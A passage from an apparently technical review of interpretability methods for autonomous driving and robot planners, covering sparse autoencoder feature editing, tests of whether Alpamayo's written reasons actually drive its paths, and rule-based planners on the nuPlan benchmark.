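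The leaky model also used the named concepts much as the strict one did. For a typical species, the two models shared about 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs. This required training in which the researchers replaced the concept scores with the correct values and penalised the model if its final answer was still wrong. Without that training, the overlap was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't try to refute the objection that leakage may make it easier for a model to learn shortcuts. He regards this as a general weakness of neural networks. In a car, a mislabelled shortcut could be worse than an unlabelled one, because an engineer who trusts the label will look for the fault elsewhere.

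Changing a concept and watching the decision is a better check than asking whether any information leaks. In the track tests, the team changed the scene by moving the car or removing the cone. They could also replay the phantom stop and give every candidate the same score for "approaching stopped vehicle", which removes the concept from the comparison if the reward layer is a simple weighted sum. If the planner then drove on, the concept was responsible for the stop; otherwise, the high score merely accompanied the decision. For the cyclist, engineers could raise the score on paths that pass close to him and check whether the planner starts avoiding them.

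Even a successful test of this kind would not explain why CW-Net detected the concept. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can report that a scene resembles training scenes with a certain label, but not why it does. An earlier version of the method compared the current scene with particular training examples, and they suggest combining the two methods. An engineer could then see which training scenes the planner had matched to the empty track, and might spot what they have in common. She could also delete the detected objects from the planner's input one at a time until the phantom vehicle's score fell. This is easier when the input is a list of objects than when it is a camera image. If no single object accounted for the score, she would have to search the activations of H and E, the layers that CW-Net left unlabelled.

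## Finding and editing features inside a driving model

An engineer can seldom name what a single activation in an unlabelled layer represents, because it usually responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than a layer has activations by spreading each property over several activations and using each activation for several properties.

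Suppose a layer has only two activations but must represent three properties. Training has given each property a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the two activations: (1, 0) for a nearby cyclist, (0, 1) for a red light and (0.6, 0.8) for a car ahead. When only a car is present, at strength 2, the layer holds (1.2, 1.6). An engineer who has noticed that the first activation rises near cyclists will see the 1.2 and infer a cyclist who isn't there, because identifying the car requires reading both numbers together.

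A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such directions. Researchers train it on activations from a finished model, which they leave unchanged. The encoder E converts a layer's activations x into a list of feature strengths z, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

z = TopK(E x)

x̂ = D z

TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts E and D to minimise the average squared difference ‖x − x̂‖², without labels. Because only k features are available at a time, the autoencoder reconstructs activations best when its features match patterns that recur in them. Researchers hope that these patterns are the properties the driving model uses.

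Suppose that in the toy layer k is 1 and the encoder measures how well the activations match each direction. For (1.2, 1.6), the three strengths are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The autoencoder keeps only the largest, which belongs to the car, and the decoder rebuilds the activations exactly as 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). If a cyclist is added at strength 0.3, the layer holds (1.5, 1.6) and the strengths become 1.5, 1.6 and 2.18. The autoencoder again keeps only the car and rebuilds (1.31, 1.74). The squared error is only 0.06, but the cyclist is missing from the list of features. A larger k loses less but leaves more features to read for every decision.

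### From a layer to a named feature

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied this method to two published end-to-end models, GTRS and iPad. Both models score many candidate trajectories and choose the best. GTRS predicts a separate score for each aspect of driving, such as making progress, staying on the road surface, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights, so researchers can see which scores a feature affects.

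They began by choosing the last layer before the scoring, where each candidate has its own vector of moderate size. By then the model has combined the camera input, the car's motion and the route command, and it computes the scores directly from the result. A feature in an earlier layer might represent something that the scoring never uses.

To name the features, Motzkus and Bernhard looked up the recorded scenes in which each one was strongest and checked what those scenes had in common. They also grouped features that tended to be active together. One group corresponded to intersections and lane markings, another to following other road users, and another to straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Heat maps of the camera image also gave clues, but they can mislead because a feature for weather or lighting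 has no particular place in the image, and because the image layers in GTRS tend to produce a false bright patch in the middle. Motzkus and Bernhard don't expect to find a clear name for every feature.

Motzkus and Bernhard also removed inputs to see which features changed. Removing the rear camera changed none of iPad's features and had no measurable effect on its predictions. An engineer investigating a collision with a car that came from behind would be wrong to assume that iPad had taken the car into account just because the camera had recorded it. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on the same dataset, NAVSIM, may ignore the rear camera too. The rear-camera result is probably their most useful finding for a developer, who could get it without an autoencoder by comparing the planned paths with and without the camera.

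An active feature need not count in favour of the chosen path. In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was strongly active, but it counted against the path the model chose, which went straight on. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore traced the effect of each feature on each score in two stages. The first is a quick estimate,

(∂f / ∂zᵢ) × (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

where f is the score, zᵢ is the strength of feature i and z̄ᵢ is its average. The estimate is large if the score is sensitive to the feature and the feature is unusually strong or weak in this scene. For the most promising features, they then replaced the strength with its average, recomputed the score and recorded the change. Unlike a probe, this second stage tests whether the model uses the feature.

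They expected the "car ahead" features to affect the collision scores, but these features affected every score, and one of them, feature 58, influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. This looks like causal confusion again, because cars often queue at lights, so a car close ahead is a fair sign of a junction. A planner that relies partly on the car ahead to assess traffic lights could make mistakes when it is first in the queue, though the study doesn't show this happening. The tracing also used only the ten scenes in which each feature was strongest. As expected, the same features had a much greater influence on the collision scores for candidate paths that would hit the car ahead.

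### Three features switched off

Feature 177 had a negative influence on several scores, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. To repair the model, Motzkus and Bernhard set all three to zero in every scene and had GTRS choose its paths again. They then scored the paths using the benchmark's rules rather than the model's predictions. The benchmark's overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, rule-following and progress.

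| Measure (higher is better) | Autoencoder inserted | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Keeping to the right direction of travel | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Without the autoencoder, GTRS scored 0.524. Inserting it lowered the score to 0.496, because the scoring layers then received slightly inaccurate reconstructions of the activations. Switching off the three features raised the score above 0.524. The edit needs no new recordings or retraining, and a developer could undo it in seconds. It also leaves every weight in the original model unchanged, whereas retraining can disrupt driving that was sound before.

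The repair is strange, though, because the study never explains what the three features represent. It does explain the role of feature 58, but that feature stayed switched on. Removing it could hardly have improved the benchmark result, since the traffic-light score was already almost perfect. After a crash, a developer who had made this edit could report that the car drove better without feature 177, but not what had been wrong with the feature.

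The study also doesn't say which scenes the researchers used to pick the features. They report the improvement on NAVSIM's evaluation set. If they also picked the features using those scenes, the result will look better than it would on new roads, because 256 features offer about 2.8 million possible sets of three, and some will suit any given collection of scenes. Holding back a random share of the scenes for testing wouldn't be enough, since NAVSIM contains many scenes from the same drive, and some from the same place on different dates. A fair test would pick the features on some drives and measure the improvement on drives in other places.

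The autoencoder's settings also affect the driving score. Motzkus and Bernhard trained twelve versions for GTRS, varying the type, the number of features and k. With no features switched off, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.552. The best version, with 1,024 features and 128 active at a time, beat the original model by 0.028, which is part of the 0.069 by which the edited model beat the original. Nobody has explained this improvement without edits, so part of the benefit of an edit might come from the way the autoencoder distorts the activations.

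For the edit, the researchers used a smaller autoencoder, with 256 features and 64 active at a time, because it kept the car's speed and route command in more distinct features and they worried that larger versions would memorise particular scenes. Those are sensible reasons, but if the model packs more properties into the layer than the roughly 256 numbers it has, an autoencoder of the same size can't give each property its own feature. Sixty-four active features are also a lot for a person to read at once. The study reports the edit for this version only, so it is unclear whether another version would have led them to the same fault.

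The fall in progress makes it harder to tell whether the edit repaired the model. A car that plans to cover less ground has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something. Some caution was needed, since a score of 0.746 for staying on the drivable area is poor, and the published examples show the edited model keeping to its lane where the original took a risky path. But feature 177 may simply have made the car more likely to keep moving. The researchers could test this by making the original model prefer slower candidates until its progress also fell to 0.538. If it then stayed on the road as reliably as the edited model, the edit would be just an indirect way of slowing the car down. They could also switch off three features at random, but they report neither comparison.

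Even if a slower car is safer on average, the edit applies in every scene, including those where slowness is a hazard. Reluctance to move helps beside a cyclist but may be dangerous when joining a motorway. The benchmark is open-loop, so it would not show drivers behind the car braking or swerving around it. The edit would count as a repair if the model stopped making the original errors in traffic that reacts to the car, and still pulled out when it should.

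### Changing the image, then the feature

Gagvani and colleagues came closer to testing what individual features mean. Their planner uses one front camera and combines all the information it uses for planning into a single vector of 384 numbers, from which it proposes 50 trajectories. Their autoencoder has 384 features, of which 24 can be active at once. Across more than 100,000 validation scenes, 44 were never active.

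Features that tended to be active together formed four main groups, which corresponded to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The researchers recovered the route command with 98.3 percent accuracy by assigning each scene to its most active group. The command was one of the planner's inputs, so this result mainly shows that the autoencoder preserved it. To test how much the features depended on the camera, the researchers recombined images with different commands and motion histories. The image played a part in only about a third of the variation in the features.

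To see what the image contributed, the researchers edited it. They used a vision-language model to review 1,000 scenes, which yielded suitable changes for 615 of them, such as turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian. An image editor then made the changes. The car's past motion and the command stayed the same, so any difference in the features or the planned path had to come from the image. In one scene, turning the light red changed the planned path from driving on to stopping. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. An engineer whose car has run a red light can use this test to check whether the planner responds to the light at all.

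Some edits went wrong. In one, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the street and deleted the parked cars, so a change in the path could have been a response to any of these. In another, it added a clear stop sign, but the path hardly shortened. Gagvani and colleagues list this among the failures of their editing method, but it may be a failure of the planner, which is what a developer would want to find.

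They then left the image alone and strengthened single features:

zᵢ′ = max(0, zᵢ + α sᵢ)

Here sᵢ reflects how much the feature normally varies, and α sets the size of the change. The decoder converts the changed list back into activations, and the rest of the planner runs as usual. Strengthening feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested, even though the feature belongs to the group for fast straight driving. An engineer who had named it after that group might have expected it to keep the car moving. The mismatch may arise simply because only a moving car needs to brake.

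Edited images might suggest a better name for a feature. If a feature becomes stronger when a light in the image is edited to red, strengthening that feature by hand should make the car brake. Gagvani and colleagues tested this on the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The predicted direction of the effect on braking was right in 61 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the effect. In unedited scenes, a feature's association with sharper curves predicted the direction of its effect on steering only 40 percent of the time.

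Finally, they used the features to improve the planner without retraining it. They trained a small network, called an adapter, to predict the error in the planner's score for each of the 50 proposals, then used the corrected scores to choose again. The average distance from the human driver's path fell by 3.44 percent, or about five centimetres, from 1.40 metres. The chosen proposal's average rank among the 50 improved from 16.7 to 15.6.

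Most of that improvement had little to do with readable features. An adapter that received the raw activations cut the error by 2.74 percent, and one with an encoder of the same size, trained from random weights together with the adapter, cut it by 2.86 percent. The sparse features therefore reduced the error by only roughly one more centimetre. The researchers used the same validation data to decide when to stop training the adapter and to measure the result, which makes all three versions look better than they are. They also give no figures for repeated training runs, so the extra centimetre could be due to chance. Although people can partly name the features the adapter uses, the adapter is itself a trained network, and nobody has explained its corrections.

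### What robot arms add

Neither study tested an edited planner by letting it drive, either on a road or in a closed-loop simulator. The nearest evidence comes from robots that run vision-language-action models, which are first trained on images and text and then learn to produce movements. Most of these robots are tabletop arms, whose failures do little harm, such as dropping a bowl. Methods developed for language models may not work as well on vision-language-action models. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues caution that insights from language models do not carry over trivially, partly because vision-language-action models handle several kinds of input and output.

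Inserting an autoencoder can do far more harm than it did in GTRS. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) inserted one into a model called π0.5. The autoencoder reproduced more than 95 percent of the variation in the activations it was trained on, but the robot's success rate in simulation fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent. The researchers had averaged the activations for 50 parts of the coming movement, which erased the difference between approaching an object and handling it. In another model, OpenVLA, inserting an autoencoder at any layer but the last reduced success to zero, because small errors changed the output to the wrong movement command. If developers keep an autoencoder in a car so that they can switch off features, it becomes a new part of the driving system, and they would have to test it like any other part.

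Researchers disagree about whether features have general meanings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) could interpret 95 of the 120 features they sampled. But they classed most features as memorised, meaning that they responded to particular episodes or scenes. The share of memorised features ranged from 89 to 99.6 percent, depending on the model and its training data. These percentages are rough, because the classifier used to estimate them was trained on only 30 hand-labelled features for each dataset. The model with the most varied training data had the highest share of general features.

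In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) attribute this result to Swann and colleagues' method, which averaged the activations for all the image patches and words at each moment. Averaging can blur features together, so Ahmed and colleagues kept the activations separate. They also set a stricter standard for names, accepting one only if it was true at least 90 percent of the time the feature was active, in recordings not used to choose the name. Many features met this standard, but none of OpenVLA's individual neurons did. Motzkus and Bernhard named their driving features from the strongest examples without such a test, but could add one with little extra work.

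Steering has had partial success on robot arms. When Swann and colleagues strengthened a feature that is normally active just before a grasp, the simulated arm hovered over the object and never picked it up. When they strengthened a feature for carrying, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. Many other features with clear meanings had little effect or unpredictable effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that, on a real arm, steering with "low" and "slow" neurons lowered and slowed the movement, but steering with "high" and "fast" neurons made almost no difference.

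Ahmed and colleagues found a more worrying exception in π0.5. In OpenVLA, holding a feature at a high value moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. In π0.5, doing this with one feature pushed the arm opposite to its named direction, and the share of steps in the named direction fell from 36 to 6 percent. The feature had still passed the test for its name, because it did accompany movement in that direction. If a "braking" feature in a driving model behaved the same way, a developer who strengthened it would make the car brake less.

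They also used named features to diagnose failures, which is closer to what a crash investigator needs. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, video can't show whether the model had the bowl's position wrong or closed the gripper too early. If the feature for closing the gripper is active and the one for being near the bowl is not, the model probably closed it too early. Uber's logs allowed this kind of distinction in Tempe. So far the diagnoses are often wrong. For OpenVLA, the method identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases. On a real arm, the best version of its alarm caught 8 of 11 failures in a pot-and-stove task, with one false alarm, but the main versions were not clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the operator, who stopped attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, leaving little of each failure to detect.

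A feature can also have a convincing name but mean something else. Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations during one task and copied them into the same model during another. In simulation, π0.5 repeated the first task's movements in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes, although the scene was different. In a test on a real arm, they moved the block 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block if there was one and otherwise closed on nothing. The activations therefore represented something closer to "go to this spot" than "pick up the block".

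Strengthening a single feature would not have exposed this, because the block and the spot always appeared together in the training data. The same problem could go unnoticed in driving data. If most of the red lights in a dataset are at a few dozen junctions, a feature that seems to represent red lights may instead represent those junctions. A developer would have to test the feature at junctions the model has never seen, with the light on red and then on green.

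## Driving models that state their reasons in words

Working out what a feature inside a driving model represents is slow, and the answer may still be wrong. A model built around a language model can instead describe what it is doing in a sentence anyone can read. Wayve presented two early examples, LINGO-1 in 2023, which commented on driving, and LINGO-2 in 2024, which both drove and commented. The best-documented recent case is NVIDIA's Alpamayo family, which outputs a trajectory along with a written reason, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side."

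As with Tesla's written explanations, only an experiment can show whether the truck actually caused the nudge.

### How Alpamayo learns to give reasons

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the company labelled 700,000 video segments with reasons for the vehicle's actions. Earlier datasets contained vague advice ("be cautious"), irrelevant remarks about sunny weather, and reasons that cited events still to come, which the labeller knew about from watching the whole clip.

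When a recorded driver slows down for a cyclist, NVIDIA's labelling tool splits the clip about half a second before the slowing begins. An annotator first watches only the two seconds before the split and marks whatever might matter, such as the cyclist and a parked van. The annotator then watches the six seconds after the split and picks the driver's decision from a fixed list, with at most one entry for speed (such as "yield") and one for steering (such as "lane change"), and then writes a sentence linking the decision to things marked in the first step. People label roughly a tenth of the data, and large models such as GPT-5 label the rest in similar steps.

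This keeps later events out of the reasons, but each label is still an observer's guess about why a human driver acted. A model trained to reproduce the labels learns to write what an observer would write about a scene. This step does not tie the model's sentences to its own computation.

On the road, the model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes its reason word by word. A second network, the action expert, then produces the path as a list of accelerations and curvatures for the next six seconds or so. It starts from random numbers and improves them in five or ten small steps:

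a′ = a + δ v(a, o, w)

Here a is the current list, a′ is the improved one, δ is the step size and v is the correction that the expert computes. The correction depends on the observations o (images and motion) and on the written reason w. Because the expert receives o directly, it can compute the correction from the images without using the written reason. The concept layer in CW-Net prevented this by passing only concept scores to the final layer.

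NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning with three rewards to make the model's stated reasons match its path. The first reward comes from another language model, which grades each reason from 0 to 5 against the labelled reason. For the second, a rule-based program converts the path into simple manoeuvres and compares them with the behaviour the model described, awarding 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. The third penalises collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path. The table shows the results as NVIDIA added these rewards to a small version of the model.

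| Training | Grade for reasons | Agreement of reason and path | Distance from human path (m) | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 6.9 |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 5.8 |
| Rewards for good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 6.2 |
| All three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 3.7 |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for giving good reasons, its sentences improved but matched the path less often. The agreement reward corrected this, but the program behind it checks only what the car did, not why. If the sentence says the car is slowing for a pedestrian and the car slows, the program awards a 1 even if something else caused it to slow.

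### Driving with and without reasons

To test whether the reasons helped, NVIDIA trained another version on the same clips to output only paths. On difficult recordings, the best of six proposed paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's path for the version that gave reasons, compared with 0.99 metres for the version that didn't. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road 11 percent of the time with reasons and 17 percent without them.

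NVIDIA also reports that close encounters with other road users fell by 25 percent, from 4 to 3 percent of scenarios. That is a difference of about one scenario in 75, and the margins of error are two to three percentage points. The distance driven between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres, but it hardly changed (0.86 and 0.87) when NVIDIA left out encounters that were not the car's fault. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not react. NVIDIA's results are therefore fair evidence of better road-keeping but weak evidence of fewer near misses.

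A model can also score well in this simulator without writing reasons. The camera-only model in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) scored higher than both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. It has 68 million weights, too few for a language component like the one in Alpamayo, which has about 10 billion weights in total.

Even if a car drives better after learning to state its reasons, it may not be acting on them. Learning to write about stopped trucks may just have made the network better at noticing them. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) separate functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared Alpamayo's reasons before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even where the reasons stayed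 the same or got worse.

### Changing the words

Suppose a car slows on a street where a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb and the car ahead is braking, and the model outputs the explanation "slowing for the pedestrian." If the path actually depended on the car ahead, the model may not slow for a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, and an engineer who trusts the explanation will have no reason to check. A researcher can test the explanation directly by rewriting it while leaving the images unchanged, or by erasing the pedestrian from the images and running the model again.

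Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did both. Any change of wording might disturb a network a little, so for each scene they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

Δ = d(edited reason) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the average distance between the new path and the one the model produced with its own reason. The table gives Δ in metres for three models on the same 349 driving events. The last row instead gives d when the researchers blanked the cameras.

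| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason deleted | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Reason replaced by meaningless characters | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision copied from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Decision rewritten as a different one | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's output depends on having some text in the usual place, but depends little on what that text means. A fourth model, ORION, behaved similarly on another dataset. Alpamayo-1.5, which NVIDIA (2026) released in March and whose training included reinforcement learning, does respond to the meaning of its stated reason, and a false reason can push it off course. Yet deleting the reason changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did, so in ordinary driving the model seems to produce much the same path with or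 without a reason.

Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even the most effective rewrite had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a harsh comparison, because passing a truck on the left instead of the right may shift a path by a metre or two, while a car without cameras may do almost anything. It is also unclear whether a planner should obey a false sentence. If the images show a pedestrian and the text says the road is clear, the safe response is to trust the images, since a planner that followed only the text would hit the pedestrian.

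They also compared unedited sentences with unedited paths. When Alpamayo-1.5 generated a sentence about going left or right, its path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. For Alpamayo-R1, the figure was 59 of 121. The measure may account for part of the mismatch, since a car that nudges left around a truck and then returns to its lane on a right-hand bend ends up on the right. Even so, an engineer cannot rely on "left" in the log to learn where the car was heading.

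AutoVLA's path agreed with its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes, but negating its stated decision moved the path only four centimetres more than paraphrasing it did. Agreement between words and path is therefore poor evidence that the words caused the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes some models that produce both from the same visual features without making either depend on the other, so the two can agree even when the words don't affect the path.

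Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found an even weaker connection between the written reasoning and the planned path in models they trained themselves. When they replaced the decision in the reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the planning score barely fell, from 92.56 to 92.39. A version with neither images nor reasoning scored 92.92. The models were mostly extending the car's own motion, the same shortcut that had let planners without cameras do well on nuScenes. When the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movement, the planned turn switched direction but the written reasoning still supported the original turn, in every sample they inspected. These results apply most directly to models that, like these, receive speed, past positions and route as text.

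*Fast ECoT* (2025) applies a similar test to robots. It interrupts a robot's written reasoning after each step, makes the robot act immediately, and measures how much the action differs from the one the robot would have taken after finishing its reasoning. A small difference means the remaining steps had little effect. The difference was notably small when the robot wrote no reasoning at all, perhaps because its developers started from OpenVLA, a model that acts without reasoning.

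### Removing the object

For the second kind of test, Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to erase the object each model had named, along with its shadow and reflections. After discarding edits that left visible traces, they had 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

The new reasons never cited the missing object. This is encouraging because it suggests that the models name things they detect in the images rather than just reciting what is common on such streets. However, the paths did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left for a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how often such contradictions occurred.

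Foutter and colleagues instead used Gemini, Google's AI model, to add fires, oncoming vehicles in the wrong lane and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, then judged whether each model's written plan and path both responded properly. Alpamayo-1.5 got both right in 4.6 percent of the scenes. In one failure, it wrote that it would yield to the cyclist, then steered without slowing down. None of the models had trained on artificial images, so these results are weak evidence of how well they drive on real roads, but the mismatch between the written plan and the path is still a fault.

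Their own planner got both right in 7.6 percent, which they present as a 1.6-fold improvement, though in a test of this size that means about five scenes instead of three. They trained it with a critic that checks five links, including whether the scene description fits the image, whether the decision follows from the justification, and whether the path carries out the decision. On ordinary driving in Germany, 61 percent of its outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43 percent for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths. Its average distance from the human driver's path grew by about 4 percent, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and scored the result, which may have inflated the planner's scores. Foutter and colleagues also concede that a model could pass every check and still compute its path in a way that differs from its stated reasoning.

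In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models what would happen if something in a scene changed, for example whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The models' share of correct answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their paths (a correlation of −0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37 percent correctly, below the 46 percent expected from guessing. The general-purpose model with which it shares a language component answered 71 percent correctly. Some of that gap may be due to format, because the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong. They also found that contradictory reasons did not change Alpamayo-1.5's path, but they tested this on only one scene. Manalu and colleagues provide better evidence, having measured a modest effect over hundreds of scenes.

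### What engineers can do with an unfaithful reason

A written reason can help reveal errors even if it did not cause the planned path. If the written plan is to stop for a red light but the path runs through the junction, an engineer can flag the mismatch without knowing which is wrong. *Do What You Say* (2025) applies this idea to robot arms by checking, while the robot runs, whether the proposed actions would carry out the written plan. A car's validation layer could run the same check.

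Stated reasons have to be worded strictly for a machine to check them. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) says that free-form reasons are readable but hard to translate into machine-checkable constraints, and uses fixed fields instead. NVIDIA is taking a similar approach with its latest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which outputs high-level decisions such as "yield" or "stop" separately from its written reasons, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.

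Such a check would currently raise many alarms. With agreement at 0.83, about one output in six fails NVIDIA's comparison, so a car that plans ten times a second would produce more than one mismatch every second. The rate on ordinary roads is probably lower, because NVIDIA measured agreement at moments when the driver had to decide something and counted as a failure any sentence its program could not interpret. Engineers could still use the mismatches after a drive to choose which recordings to study.

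Stated reasons also make recordings easier to search. After the problems with school buses, an engineer could look for every trip on which a model mentioned one. The lack of a mention would prove little, however, because the labels train the model to name only what it classifies as decisive.

None of this finds the cause of an error. In the street scene with the pedestrian and the braking car, the sentence, the decision and the path all agree, so they trigger no alarm.

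### The time it takes to write

Writing out a reason delays the driving plan. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that, on a powerful workstation processor, the model takes 29 milliseconds to produce a plan without a reason and 99 milliseconds with a 40-token reason, or roughly 30 words. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, a car travels 2.1 metres in the extra 70 milliseconds. NVIDIA treats 100 milliseconds as the usual limit for real-time driving, so a 40-token reason leaves almost no time to spare. At the same writing speed, a 400-token explanation would take 0.7 seconds, in which the car would travel 21 metres.

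This is why Alpamayo's reasons are a single sentence. Waymo instead uses its slow language component only to supply hints. Other developers train a model to reason in its activations without writing the reasoning out. This saves time, but *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* notes that there is no obvious way to verify that the benefits of written reasoning survive.

Larger models make the problem worse. NVIDIA says Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion weights. Its *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) treats larger models as a foundation for developing smaller models that can run in a car. Engineers would have to repeat any test of the large model on the smaller one, as with Waymo's student model.

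A slow robot has more time to react, since at 0.7 metres per second it moves only five centimetres in the extra 70 milliseconds. On December 3, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) introduced a way to use Alpamayo for robots other than cars. However, the tests by Manalu, Foutter and Chembu and their colleagues all used driving scenes, so the results may not carry over to a robot in a corridor.

### When people believe the explanation

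A reason shown on a dashboard may also make the person reading it less likely to catch the model's mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not it was right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that people were worse at noticing a simple model's large mistakes in predicting apartment prices when they could see how it worked, and suspected that the extra detail had overloaded them.

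Neither experiment involved driving, but a false sentence could reassure a driver just as a high concept score could in CW-Net. For example, Alpamayo-1.5 generated text saying it would yield to the cyclist, but the path it generated did not include slowing down.

NVIDIA invites developers to use Alpamayo to "move beyond 'black-box' path planning", and NVIDIA (2026) promotes Halos, its safety system for automated vehicles, as a way to build "safety and explainability" into them. These are a vendor's claims about its own products, and neither is a certification. A company that offered Alpamayo's sentences as evidence in a safety case would first have to show that the car's path depends on them, but Alpamayo-1.5 planned almost the same path when the sentence was missing.

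## Rule-based and learned planners on the same benchmarks

Concept scores, named features and written reasons are all attempts to explain a planner that people cannot read. Engineers could avoid this problem by using a planner made of written rules, if it drove well enough. A rule-based planner won a public contest that tested this in 2023, although most builders of end-to-end models assume that such a planner would not drive well enough.

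Twenty-five teams took part in the contest, which used nuPlan, the benchmark of recorded driving on which CW-Net was later tested. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) describe the winning entry in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the organisers' account, also describes the best closed-loop planner as mostly rule-based. It concludes that learned planners needed extra processing of their paths before they could drive in closed loop.

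### How the rule-based planner chose a path

The part that drove, PDM-Closed, builds on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old for following the vehicle ahead:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

The left side is the car's acceleration. On the right, v is its speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the desired gap. Engineers choose the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ. Suppose the car is following the cyclist at 5 metres per second, with a target speed of 10, a desired gap of 10 metres, a = 1 and δ = 4. When she is 20 metres ahead, the car accelerates at about 0.7 metres per second squared. At 10 metres it roughly holds its speed, and at 5 metres it brakes at about 3 metres per second squared.

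PDM-Closed considers several target speeds because any single one made the car either aggressive or slow. It finds the centre line of the lanes along the route and assumes that all other road users will keep their present speed and direction. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds, from 20 to 100 percent of the speed limit, with three positions (on the centre line or a metre to either side). It simulates four seconds of each path and scores it for traffic rules, progress and comfort. The car follows the path with the best score, but brakes hard if that path would lead to a collision within two seconds.

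If this car drove too close to the cyclist, an engineer could look up the 15 scores and the forecast behind them. Engineers can also measure what each part contributes by removing it. The closed-loop score fell from 92 to 86 without the forecasts, and from 92 to 89 without the sideways options.

### Why open-loop and closed-loop rankings disagreed

A nuPlan scenario lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map and the true position and speed of every road user, so it never has to interpret a camera image. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, distance from danger, compliance with speed limits and comfort. A collision that is the car's fault usually reduces the score to zero. In the non-reactive version, other vehicles replay their recorded movements, while in the reactive version they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The open-loop score measures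 how closely the planner's predicted path matches the human driver's over eight seconds.

Dauner and colleagues compared planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios on which their entry scored almost the same as in the contest.

| Planner | Type | Closed-loop, reactive | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Open-loop | Time per plan (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
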